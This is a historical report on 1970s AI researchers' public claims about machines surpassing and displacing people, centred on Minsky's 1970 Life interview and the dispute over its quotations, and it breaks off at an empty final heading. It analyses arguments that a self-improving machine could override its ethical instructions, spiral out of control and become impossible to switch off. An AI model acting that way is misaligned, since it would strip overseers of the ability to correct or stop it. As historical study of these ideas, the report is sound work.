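# What AI researchers of the 1970s said in public about machines surpassing and displacing humans

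## AI research and its public image around 1970

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. In the 1970s a few of its best-known researchers told the public that machines would one day think better than people and might then take control from them or replace them. The field had taken its name only in 1956, from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and most of its leading figures worked in five laboratories.

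Four people matter most in this report. Marvin Minsky, a mathematician by training, had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Edward Fredkin, a former Air Force pilot who had made money in the computer business, directed MIT's large computing laboratory, Project MAC, in the early 1970s. Hans Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford University who worked on a camera-guided robot cart and wrote about what robots would lead to. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and later attacked his colleagues' visions for the field.

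Three terms help to distinguish their claims. *Surpassing* means that machines become better than people at most or all intellectual work. *Displacement* means that people lose their control of events, their economic role or their existence to machines. *Succession* is the view that machines are humanity's heirs and will carry on its culture without it. Someone can expect surpassing but deny that it leads to displacement. Succession adds a value judgement, because calling machines heirs implies that one is content to leave things to them.

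### The laboratories and their programs

In *Shakey* (2017), Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues recall a field so small that almost everyone knew almost everyone else. Minsky and Seymour Papert led the work at MIT. John McCarthy, who had given the field its name, ran the laboratory at Stanford University. A few miles away in Menlo Park, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which depended on research contracts, had its own group. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Britain's main centre was Edinburgh, under Donald Michie. Robotics was smaller still. In *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, Raphael (1972) counted three major laboratories building robot systems in the United States, one in Britain and several in Japan.

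Most American funding for AI research came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-range research. During the 1960s ARPA gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, believed in funding people and letting them choose their projects. In Britain the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, had the same role on a smaller scale.

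Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had been in the field since 1956, remembers that its first decade produced few powerful ideas. The main one was heuristic search. A program lists the steps open to it, then the steps that could follow each of those, and uses rules of thumb to decide which branches to explore. Without such rules, the branches multiply too fast for any computer, a growth that researchers call the combinatorial explosion. For example, a game with 30 legal moves at every turn has 30⁶, or 729 million, possible sequences of six moves. The PDP-6, the largest computer that the SRI group could have bought from the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1966, did 250,000 additions a second, so it would have needed about 49 minutes to do one addition for each sequence.

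The method worked well within a narrow subject. James Slagle's program, written at MIT, solved integration problems from first-year calculus. Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, played in tournaments against people and beat some amateurs. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, also at MIT, was finishing SHRDLU, which accepted typed English commands about a simulated table of toy blocks, moved the blocks, and answered questions about what it had done and why. Neither SHRDLU nor Mac Hack could do anything outside its own subject.

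### Shakey

Shakey, a mobile robot that SRI built and rebuilt between 1966 and 1972, probably did more than any other machine to form the public's picture of AI. It began as a military idea. SRI's proposal of December 1965, which the website Cyberneticzoo reprints on its page *1967*, described "intelligent automata" that would gather and transmit information in a hostile environment, a goal to be reached between 1970 and 1980. Such machines would perceive their surroundings in rich detail, run their own experiments to test their internal models, and learn from a teacher or from chance experience. SRI therefore had high hopes before any journalist wrote about the project. ARPA sponsored it through contracts with an Air Force research centre, NASA and the Army, according to Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of the project's technical reports.

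The robot was a rack of electronics on wheels, with no arm. Two motors each drove a wheel, one on either side. A head about four feet above the floor could turn and tilt, and it carried a television camera and an optical range-finder. Seven "cat-whisker" touch sensors detected collisions, and the robot could push boxes with a bar. A separate large computer, linked to the robot by radio, did the computing. In the later version, this was a PDP-10 with less than a megabyte of main memory.

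SRI also had to adapt the surroundings to the camera, whose pictures had at most 240 by 240 points in 32 shades of grey. The rooms held only large boxes and wedges painted plain red, grey or white. Uniform overhead lighting prevented shadows, and a dark strip along the foot of the walls marked where the floor ended. After their first attempts, the researchers called their step towards a general ability to see "very small indeed".

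The first complete version, finished in 1969, turned a plan directly into a string of movements and never checked whether they had worked. One small inaccuracy anywhere could ruin the whole performance, and Raphael gave a long plan virtually no chance of success. The second version, finished in 1971, was much better. It stored its surroundings as statements in formal logic, about 170 of them in one set of experiments: where the robot stood, which door joined which rooms, which boxes it could push. A planning program, STRIPS, then worked with descriptions of the actions open to the robot. Each description had three parts, which for going through a door looked like this:

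- **Preconditions**, which must hold beforehand: the robot is next to the door, the door joins this room to the next one, and nothing blocks it.
- **A delete list** of statements that stop being true: the robot is in this room.
- **An add list** of statements that become true: the robot is in the next room.

STRIPS compared the goal with the present state and looked for an action whose add list would reduce the difference. If that action's preconditions did not hold, STRIPS made them goals too, and it repeated the process until it had a chain of actions leading from the present state to the goal. A second program, PLANEX, carried out the chain one action at a time and checked the result after each.

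One experiment, which SRI filmed, shows how the parts worked together. An operator typed an instruction to block a certain doorway with a certain box. STRIPS produced a plan of five steps: go to a door, go through it into a middle room, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place. It also stored a general form of the plan, with blanks in place of the room and door names. The researchers then put an extra box in front of the second door. The camera detected it, the software added it to the stored model, and PLANEX filled the blanks with different rooms and doors, which took the robot by another route. This kind of recovery was new in robotics, but it depended on a world of a few rooms, a few boxes and a short list of possible actions.

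The technical reports that Nilsson collected describe a robot that "moves very slowly", and the programmers designed their software around the delay. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Shakey the robot* that on a very good day the machine could form and carry out such plans "over a period of hours". Feigenbaum doubts that it covered one kilometre in its whole working life.

The popular press portrayed Shakey differently. According to SRI's *Shakey the Robot*, *The New York Times* reported on Shakey and two other robot projects in April 1968, and *National Geographic* printed its picture in November 1970. That same month, *Life* magazine introduced it as the "first electronic person" and described it rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour. The article also carried Minsky's most famous forecast. Kuipers and colleagues tell of two visitors to the laboratory, a schoolteacher who thought the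 robot was a hobby and asked the team about their "real jobs", and a general who asked whether they could mount a 36-inch blade on it. Some union leaders worried about factory work. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI was impossible in principle.

### Forecasts before 1970

By 1970, researchers had been making bold predictions in print for more than a decade. In 1958 Simon and Newell published four in the journal *Operations Research*. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs by then. They added that in the visible future machines would handle as wide a range of problems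 as the human mind had ever tackled.

Simon went further in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, predicting that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon, who was an economist as well as an AI researcher, argued that people would still have jobs, doing the work in which machines had the smallest advantage over them. In a 1967 textbook on the theory of computation, Minsky wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

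These men were at the top of their field, and they chose their own words for academic and professional readers. The magazines of 1970 therefore did not invent the optimism about dates, whatever they added to it. The three publications contain little about what machines might do once they had matched people.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, took up that question in 1965. He then held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, as History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* notes. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in three steps:

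1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. The better machines could design better ones again. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

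Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thus raised both the prospect of machines surpassing people and the danger of losing control of them in a single sentence, five years before the *Life* article. Writers still repeat the quoted phrase, for example in Gizmodo.

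The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. A machine that designs a slightly better machine starts an explosion only if the designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Otherwise, progress continues but slows down. The definition of ultraintelligence does not settle which would happen. Good thought that building the first such machine would require not only faster computers but also a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of nerve cells might hold memories and meanings. His paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a technical series that few members of the public would have read.

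### The funding cuts of the 1970s

By the time the predictions reached a wide audience, the field's funding was less secure. In 1969 the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. ARPA began to ask for useful results and shifted its support from robots to speech recognition and programs that held expert knowledge. SRI had to end the Shakey project in 1972, although the team still had plenty of ideas. Kuipers and colleagues readily admit that the robot had fallen short of its builders' original hopes.

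Speech recognition also disappointed ARPA, which had wanted a system that could take spoken commands from a pilot. The most successful program of the five-year effort, Harpy at Carnegie Mellon, came close to the official targets largely because its designers had built the permitted sentences into it. By 1974 large grants for AI were hard to find. Moravec later blamed his colleagues, who he said had promised ARPA too much in their first proposals and felt unable to promise less in the next ones, so they promised more.

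Britain's cuts to AI funding followed a single report. The Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge authority on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, to survey the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies to it, including one by Michie. Lighthill saw worth in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but very little in the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. He argued that programs that succeeded on toy problems would fail on larger ones because of the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973 alongside Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory, answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The council still cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British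 universities.

The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the description of these years as the first "AI winter", which historians often use. Membership figures support him. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The field as a whole was growing quickly, but cuts fell on the few big laboratories where Minsky, Fredkin, Moravec and Weizenbaum worked, and on those laboratories' largest projects.

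## Minsky in Life magazine, 1970: control that might never be regained

*Life*, a picture magazine for general readers, published Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* in its issue of 20 November 1970. Darrach, a film critic who also wrote profiles of stars, had gone to SRI to see the robot Shakey, which he spelled "Shaky", and had asked Minsky and others what would come after it. Minsky had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1969. In 1970 he went from running Project MAC's AI group to directing MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky*.

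The article is colourful reporting, but it also contains an argument that leads from a forecast about machine intelligence to the possibility that people lose control for good. Darrach quotes Minsky for some steps, paraphrases him or "the men at Project MAC" for others, and names no speaker for several. These differences matter because people later disputed whether Darrach had quoted Minsky accurately.

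### From average intelligence to incalculable powers

Darrach opens with a demonstration at SRI, where a scientist typed an order for a robot to push a block off a platform. The robot went from room to room until it found the platform, which was too high for its wheels. It then pushed a ramp across the floor, closed a gap between the ramp and the platform, drove up and pushed the block off. Darrach thought the task would tax a lively four-year-old, and he concluded that machines can think.

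Minsky then told him that in three to eight years, meaning between late 1973 and late 1978, there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, service a car, tell a joke, fight and play office politics. The machine would then start to educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers that Minsky called incalculable. If "a few months" means less than half a year, the machine would go from average human intelligence to incalculable powers in under a year.

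Darrach quotes Minsky directly on all of this but quotes no reason for the dates. He offers some support of his own. He writes that the chess program Mac Hack would probably be able to beat chess masters in four or five years, and that manufacturers were planning a computer that could store more than a trillion bits. A trillion bits was one estimate of the human brain's capacity, and is about 140,000 times the 7 million bits he gives for Shakey's computer. He adds that programming matters more than size, and acknowledges that it was still limited. The robot understood about 100 written words, and no program could read a book and learn from it as a person does.

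Minsky had already claimed in 1966 that a machine could improve itself. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage he published in the magazine that September. He wrote that a program could improve itself substantially if it had a rudimentary model of its own problem-solving and could recognise an improvement. It could then treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. The programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but once they had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". Minsky left open whether people could keep control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". He did not predict when this would happen, but he described the fast rise and the doubt about control four years before Darrach's article.

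The month after the *Life* article, Minsky and Papert (1970) proposed further research to ARPA, the agency that paid for their laboratory's work, in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*. They wrote that programs were good at puzzles and games but could "hardly approach the competence of a small child" wherever a problem required some understanding of space, time, economics or people's desires. Their example was the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that it drops its meat. A child can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. No program could, because nobody had written down the necessary knowledge, such as the fact that people say things for purposes other than telling the truth, or that crows sing badly.

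Minsky and Papert were convinced that a powerful intelligence could find its way in the real world with the equivalent of less than a million such statements. Writing a million, at one every five minutes, would take one person about 42 years of full-time work. They thought it unreasonable to start such a collection before there were convincing prototypes, which they were still looking for. But the collection did not have to be complete, because a program that knew a "certain amount" about the world and about how to understand things could learn more by reading, arguing and experimenting. They called this point the threshold of intellectual "bootstrapping", and expected to find it only after learning much more about how to use knowledge.

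Minsky had a low opinion of existing programs but still expected a machine with average human intelligence soon, because he thought researchers would only have to build it up to the threshold where it could learn for itself. But nobody could predict that this would take three or eight years without knowing where that threshold was.

Darrach suspected that he had fallen for a clever piece of science fiction, and he checked the forecast with other people in AI. Many thought the timetable somewhat wishful. "Give us 15 years" was a common remark, which would put the machine at about 1985. He writes that all of them agreed the machine would come, and that it could bring a third industrial revolution, end war and poverty, and compress centuries of progress in science, education and the arts. He does not name the people he asked or say how many there were.

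Many other computer scientists regarded talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". Darrach describes most of these sceptics as engineers preoccupied with the mechanical operation of the machines, and he reports none of their reasons. Others seriously doubted that circuits would ever reproduce the finer processes of the human mind, but still expected computers to become autonomous and to affect society immensely.

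### Dependence and delegation

Darrach also writes that many American industries, the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail, food distribution and the large government bureaucracies would face breakdown if their computers were disconnected. He says Western Europe and the Soviet Union would suffer almost as much, and he calls the dependence irreversible. These were the ordinary computers of 1970, which did bookkeeping and switching and had virtually no intelligence.

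People would then grow more dependent on machines by delegating more to them. Doctors were already beginning to rely on computer diagnosis. AI experts, whom Darrach does not name, believed that economic planners in business and government would gradually give computers nearly complete control of the national economy, because it was becoming too complex for the planners to manage. The Defense Department might feel forced to let machines plan strategy and tactics for reasons of efficiency, cost and speed of reaction. Diplomats would rely on computers that predicted Soviet policy by simulating the whole Soviet state, including the personalities or computers in power there.

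Darrach puts none of these predictions in quotation marks and does not name Minsky in any of them. Their reasoning is among the most plausible in the article because it does not require anyone to make a foolish decision. Each office hands over a task that the machine does faster or more cheaply, and nobody decides to hand over everything. The reasoning is less convincing about how far this would go, because Darrach slides from planners consulting a computer about tax rates to the computer having the power to set them.

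### The ethical instructions

If people's survival depends on decisions made by machines, something has to ensure that those decisions serve people's interests. Minsky said, in Darrach's paraphrase, that there is no guarantee of this unless people provide one, and that doing so would be hard. People have not even managed to guarantee that their own decisions serve their interests.

The article then makes its strongest claim, without attributing it to anyone. According to the article, programmers could have a supercomputer test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but since the computer would be autonomous, it could "presumably" also write a program that countermanded these ethical instructions. This would require no malice and would be "merely a matter of computer creativity overcoming external restraints". A headline on the same page repeats the words about malice and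 adds quotation marks, so a reader could easily take them for Minsky's.

Much here depends on the word "autonomous", and Darrach had prepared readers for it a few pages earlier by describing the views of two other scientists. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, was working with Feigenbaum on programs that solved problems in chemistry. They had found it slow to write a new program for every problem, so Lederberg wanted to give the computer general rules for programming and let it write its own. He was convinced that computers would be able to do this in any field in the reasonably near future. Peter Ossorio, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, credited computers with free will. He argued that any system that does one thing after another has more options than it can use and must choose among them, and that both people and computers are such systems.

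Ossorio's argument is not enough to support the article's conclusion. A chess program also chooses among more moves than it can make, but it follows a rule that its programmer gave it, and choosing moves does not lead it to change that rule. Lederberg's idea adds the ability to write new programs, but no reason to write one that cancels the ethical test. A machine whose only aim was to benefit people would have no use for such a program. The danger arises if the machine has some other aim, such as running an economy efficiently, and a separate ethical test gets in the way. Darrach seems to have this in mind when he writes of a computer that "rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligation".

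Minsky later described a similar worry and explained its mechanism more clearly. In *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, Minsky (1984) imagined a future in which people tell computers what they want and let them choose the means. The more freedom people leave to a servant of any kind, he wrote, the greater the risk that it misinterprets their goals and that they notice too late. He compared this with the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He wrote that the "ultimate risk" would come with programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful, because "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for such machines to put their own goals ahead of people's.

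The 1984 text makes it more believable that the unattributed passage in *Life* came from conversations with Minsky, but cannot prove it. In *Life* the machine gets round the right instruction its designers installed, whereas in the 1984 text the fault is already in the design and greater power makes it dangerous. The 1984 version is easier to defend because it does not require explaining why a machine would turn against an aim it had.

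### The spiral and the off switch

According to Darrach, the men at Project MAC found another possibility more unsettling. A computer that can program a computer would be followed fairly soon by one that can design and build a computer far more intelligent than itself, and so on indefinitely. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, though Darrach does not mention Good. Darrach paraphrases the reasoning but quotes Minsky's comment on it: "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control."

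The earlier forecast was of one machine that people build and write instructions for, and that then educates itself quickly. In the spiral, each machine designs the next, so after the first round people no longer write the instructions directly. Any safeguards they gave the first machine would have to survive every redesign. Darrach writes that people could try to monitor the machines, but that this was already difficult with the larger computers of 1970, and later ones might be too complex to follow.

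Darrach then raises the objection that people could simply unplug a machine that got out of hand. He quotes two replies from Minsky. The first was that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy would be "like cutting off its food supply". The second was that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, so if the Americans switched off their system, "they would have us at their mercy".

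In the first reply, the obstacle to switching the machine off is people's dependence on it. They would ruin themselves by doing so, so the machine does not have to defend its switch. An economist might object that people can keep older systems and trained staff in reserve, along with the ability to run at least the essential services by hand. That would work for as long as someone paid for it, but Darrach's reasons for delegating to machines, efficiency and cost, are also reasons to stop paying for a reserve that nobody uses.

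The second reply is that even a government willing to bear the damage at home might keep a machine it no longer trusted, for fear of what a rival government would do. But the figure of three years fits badly with the rest of the forecast. If a machine can go from average intelligence to incalculable powers in under a year, a country three years behind would have nothing comparable when the leader switched its machine off. It could still use ordinary weapons to attack a country that had just shut down its defences. So the rivalry matters mainly because military control was delegated to the machine earlier in the argument, and much less because of the race in AI.

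### Sufferance and pets

Darrach reports, again in paraphrase, that Minsky and Papert believed people would have to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. If a computer that directed the economy or the nuclear defences put efficiency first, it could destroy the social order or mankind itself. Minsky's famous remarks follow directly: "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." People would then survive "at their sufferance". He added: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

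In this setting, the remarks describe what would follow if people handed over essential systems before solving the problem of control, which Minsky and Papert wanted them to solve first. People would lose control, and what happened to them afterwards would depend on the machines. Of the possible outcomes, Minsky's quoted words describe only the lucky one, in which people are kept as pets. The possibility that a computer might destroy mankind is in Darrach's sentence.

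Minsky's quoted words contain most of an argument even without Darrach's paraphrase. A machine reaches human intelligence and quickly passes it. Limited human minds may be unable to control it, the spiral may run away, and switching the system off would be ruinous. If people lose control, they may never regain it. But Minsky is not quoted saying why the machines would act against people's interests. That reason appears only in the passages about efficiency and the ethical instructions, which Darrach wrote in his own words. Anyone who cites the article for the view that a machine might override its ethical programming is therefore citing Darrach, and perhaps Minsky through him.

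### Benefits and the warning to the Pentagon

Minsky also expected substantial benefits. "The machine dehumanized man, but it could rehumanize him," he told Darrach. Darrach explains that computers could take over all routine work and even tedious thinking, freeing billions of people to do mostly as they pleased. Herbert Simon was less sure that they would enjoy it. He said the Puritan work ethic might crumble too fast and masses of people might succumb to "the diseases of leisure". In 1965 he had stressed that people would still have jobs, so this was at least a change of emphasis.

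The people at Project MAC expected a blow to human self-esteem even without a catastrophe. When Darrach asked whether evolution in circuits had replaced evolution in protoplasm, Minsky answered, "And why not?" The human brain, he said, is just "a computer that happens to be made out of meat". Minsky was smiling, and Darrach thought he had lived too long among ideas and circuits. Minsky's answer does not fit easily with the fears about control, because a person who is content for circuits to take over from protoplasm has less to fear from losing it. The 1966 passage shows the same ambivalence in its doubt about whether people would even want to keep control.

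Yet Minsky also said of the Pentagon officials who funded the research that he had "warned them again and again" about entering "very dangerous country", and that they did not seem to understand. Life printed these words, too, in quotation marks.

The funding proposal of December 1970 contains no such warning and no date for a machine with human intelligence. Minsky and Papert caution ARPA only about SHRDLU, the program that moved simulated toy blocks. They say that their sample conversation shows the program at its best, and that it would do less well if the operator changed the subject. The lack of a broader warning is weak evidence against Minsky's claim, because a request for a year's money is an unlikely place to discuss the end of human control, and he could have given his warnings in conversation. However, the article's only evidence that he gave them is his own statement.

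### Quillian's loyalty

At the end of the article, Darrach, confused and worried, goes to Ross Quillian for comfort. He describes Quillian as an expert on computer memory, a warm man with a house full of dogs and children, and one of the best-balanced people in the field. Quillian had presented a program and a theory of language in *The Teachable Language Comprehender* (1969), work he did for Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. ARPA also sponsored that work.

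Quillian said he hoped people and the ultimate machines could work together without conflict. If they could not, he said, people might have to choose sides, and he knew which he would choose: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise."

Darrach ends the article with this remark and does not comment on it. In that position it most naturally means that Quillian would side with the machines, presumably because they would be more intelligent. Taken literally, it leaves open which side he would take, since people are intelligent life too. The remark comes closer to the idea of succession than any other statement in the article. Minsky treats the loss of control as something to fear. Quillian hopes to avoid a conflict, but he does not think that being human gives people a special claim on his loyalty if one comes.

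### Which steps depend on the date

The forecast of three to eight years is the most exact claim in the article, and it was wrong. Very little of the rest depends on it. Darrach's other informants gave 15 years instead and still concluded that the machine would come. Changing the forecast to 50 years would make the later steps of the argument no stronger or weaker.

| Step | Needs the date? | What it does need |
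|---|---|---|
| Society cannot do without its computers | No | Computers in essential services, which existed in 1970 |
| People delegate economic and military decisions | No | Machines that are cheaper or faster at particular tasks |
| A machine overrides its ethical instructions | No | An aim that conflicts with them, and the ability to reprogram itself |
| Machines design better machines without end | No | Improvements that do not become too hard to find |
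| Nobody dares to switch the system off | No | Dependence with no reserve, or a dangerous rival |
| People must solve the problem of control within a few years | Yes | A human-level machine by 1978 |

A later date gives researchers more time to learn how to control such machines, but it also gives industry and government more time to become dependent on computers, which makes them harder to switch off. Which effect is larger depends on how much people work on control in the meantime. By Minsky's account, the officials who funded the research were not listening.

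The speed of the rise matters much more than the date. If a machine goes from average intelligence to far beyond any person in a few months, its owners have little time to notice and correct a fault in its aims, and they may not be able to recover from the first serious mistake. If the same rise takes 30 years, people can study each generation of machines, repair what goes wrong and decide how much to delegate to the next. Minsky is quoted as stating the speed as a fact, with no more support than the date. The texts of 1966 and December 1970 explain how a machine might begin to improve itself, but neither explains why it would go from average to genius in months.

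Dependence would still be a problem if machine intelligence rose slowly. A country that delegated enough to its computers and kept no reserve could lose the practical ability to overrule them, even if none of them was a genius. It could then no longer stop the machines safely, although they would not wish to rule people or keep them as pets unless they had aims of their own.

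## Whether Minsky was quoted accurately

Minsky disowned the forecast of three to eight years when he saw it in print, and one of Shakey's builders accused Darrach of describing things he had never seen. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected the main accounts of both complaints. Each quotation has to be judged separately, because the forecast is the only one Minsky is known to have specifically denied.

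### What Minsky denied

In *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI first published in 1979, Pamela McCorduck blamed "scurrilous publicity" for Shakey's fame. She says the article upset Minsky so much that he wrote "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him". The plural suggests that he objected to more than one quotation, but the passage Muehlhauser reproduces does not list them.

Daniel Crevier's history *AI* (1993) repeats the forecast of three to eight years, then reports that Minsky "vehemently denied having made it" and issued a letter denouncing the article. Minsky denied it again in an interview for *HAL's Legacy* (Stork 1998), a book about the computer in the film *2001*, calling the quotation "made up".

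The forecast is therefore the only part that Minsky certainly disowned. None of the three accounts has him specifically denying the remarks that people might never get control back, that they would survive at the machines' sufferance, or that the machines might keep them as pets. The rebuttal that McCorduck mentions may have covered these remarks too. Its text would settle the matter, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. Minsky might have written that he never gave a forecast, that Darrach got the number of years wrong, or that Darrach left out his qualifications. McCorduck and Crevier do not say in these passages whether *Life* printed any of the rebuttal.

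If Minsky protested in 1970, he was not simply escaping a failed prediction, because the eight years had only just begun. But the accounts of his protest come from books published after the eight years were over. Minsky also had a reason to disown even an accurate quotation. The article appeared a month before he and Papert asked ARPA for more money, and it reported him criticising the Pentagon officials who paid for his research.

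### What Darrach saw at SRI

Bertram Raphael, who led the Shakey project with Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson, told McCorduck that Darrach had seemed sincere and completely taken the team in, then wrote "as if he'd seen many things he never saw". Raphael said the team was changing from one computer system to another during the whole visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". Yet Darrach's article opens with a demonstration in which he hurries down a corridor to keep up with the robot.

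The project's history supports Raphael. Between the first version in late 1969 and the second in 1971, the team replaced almost everything except the vehicle. Darrach's article came out between these dates and mentions work that Minsky and Papert had begun that autumn. If he visited SRI in 1970, he was there during the rebuilding.

Photographs from October 1969 show Shakey carrying out almost the same order that Darrach describes, so he did not invent the feat. SRI made a 24-minute film of that year's demonstrations, according to its Artificial Intelligence Center. Most likely, Darrach watched the film or heard someone describe the experiment, and rewrote it as something he had seen in person.

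This would also explain the speed Darrach reported, since a film can leave out the waiting. His figure of four miles an hour is a brisk walking pace, at which Shakey would cover a kilometre in a little over nine minutes. Shakey probably never covered that distance in its whole working life, according to Kuipers and colleagues.

Darrach also writes that if somebody moves the platform, the robot looks around, finds it again and keeps pushing the ramp. An unnamed SRI scientist adds that the person who moved it gets "a strange prickling" from being hunted by an intelligent machine. Only the second version of the software could recover from such a change, and SRI had not finished that version when the article came out. Perhaps the staff told Darrach what they were building and he described it in the present tense.

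His boldest claim is that Shakey, with the right devices and basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from the earth, collecting rocks and deciding for itself to lay plank bridges over crevices. Crevier remarked that the real robot could barely get along a straight corridor. People had at least considered using such machines in space. Electronics (1967), a trade magazine, had reported that NASA was said to be interested in them.

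Darrach also gets two names wrong. He calls Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, "Ronald Turing", and he spells the robot Shakey's name "Shaky" throughout. According to the Computer History Museum, Rosen recalled that the team spent a month looking for a good name, until one of them pointed out that the thing "shakes like hell" and suggested Shakey. Someone who had only heard the name would naturally leave out the "e". The contents page of *Life* (1970) has the same spelling, so the magazine's editors also missed the mistake.

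Darrach gets other details right, including the robot's sensors and its use of the baseboards to find its way. He gives its computer's memory as 7 million bits, or about 875,000 bytes, which fits the machine that SRI used for the second version. He had evidently talked to people who knew the robot well.

### How far the errors discredit the quotations

The misspelled names are only weak evidence that Darrach misquoted Minsky, because a reporter can get a name wrong and still record accurately what someone says. The exaggeration about the moon shows poor judgement about machines, but Darrach wrote it in his own words and attributed it to no one.

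The demonstration is far more damaging. If Raphael was right, Darrach claimed to have witnessed something he had not, and a writer who does that may also be willing to improve or invent a quotation. Raphael accused him of this too, saying that many direct quotations "were imaginary or completely out of context". Those are different charges, because someone quoted out of context did say the words. Raphael did not identify the quotations he meant. He was also in a poor position to know what Minsky had told Darrach, because Minsky worked at MIT, on the other side of the country. Muehlhauser cites no separate objection from Rosen or Nilsson.

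Darrach's article describes at least one part of the work at MIT correctly. He reports that in the autumn of 1970 Minsky and Papert began a two-year "crash attack" on learning, trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. He quotes Papert saying that it takes a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch. Their research proposal of that December, which includes the fable of the fox and the crow, describes the same problem, and the remark Darrach attributes to Papert fits it.

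Darrach's claim that he checked the forecast with other researchers is weaker evidence. If he did, he had a forecast from Minsky, or at least believed he had one. But Darrach is the only source for these conversations.

### What Minsky said elsewhere

Minsky's other forecasts allowed much more time. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. In his 1967 textbook he allowed a generation, which would mean until 1992 if a generation is 25 years, whereas the forecast in *Life* runs out in 1978. Someone who expected such a machine by 1978 would have had little reason to allow a generation in 1967, although the two forecasts are strictly compatible, since anything that happens within eight years also happens within a generation.

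Minsky could also be very modest about his machines. In May 1967 he told *Electronics* that his computer, which had an electronic eye and a mechanical arm, could so far only stack identical blocks. The next step was to try curved blocks of different sizes. These remarks fit badly with a promise of human intelligence by the mid-1970s, but they don't rule one out, because Minsky thought the main thing missing was the right programs.

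Minsky had said as much in a 1961 panel discussion about the IBM 704, a computer from 1954. He doubted that it could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", but thought it possible if the machine had a larger memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone of the 2010s can do about 2.9 million times as many calculations per second as the 704. Someone who thinks existing computers may be nearly powerful enough can easily imagine success within a few years, since it would take only a good idea about programming. The 1961 remark is the best reason to believe that Minsky might have told a reporter something close to the forecast in *Life*.

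Minsky's memory of his views is not much help. In the interview for *HAL's Legacy* he said that he had believed in "realism", and cited McCarthy's estimate that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no use of a similar range before McCarthy's in 1977, and none by Minsky before 1981. In his 1967 textbook, Minsky had been "convinced" that a generation would be enough. In the interview, he may have been projecting a later, more cautious opinion back onto 1970.

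Minsky's fears about control have much better support, because he published them under his own name. In the 1966 passage on self-improving programs that Scientific American reprinted, he already doubted that people could keep control. He added that, whether or not they did, the presence on earth of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change people's activities and aspirations. The magazine fairly called the passage a "veiled warning" in its 2016 headline.

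This passage lacks several parts of the argument in *Life*. Minsky gave no date in 1966 and did not say that the machine would go from average intelligence to genius in months. He also did not mention people's dependence on computers, the difficulty of switching them off, or the possibility that people could never regain control once they lost it.

Darrach might have read the 1966 article and modelled some of his quotations on it. If so, the resemblance would not prove that Minsky spoke the words in 1970. It would still be right to attribute the shared ideas to Minsky, who had published them four years earlier.

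### The forecast, the loss of control and the pets

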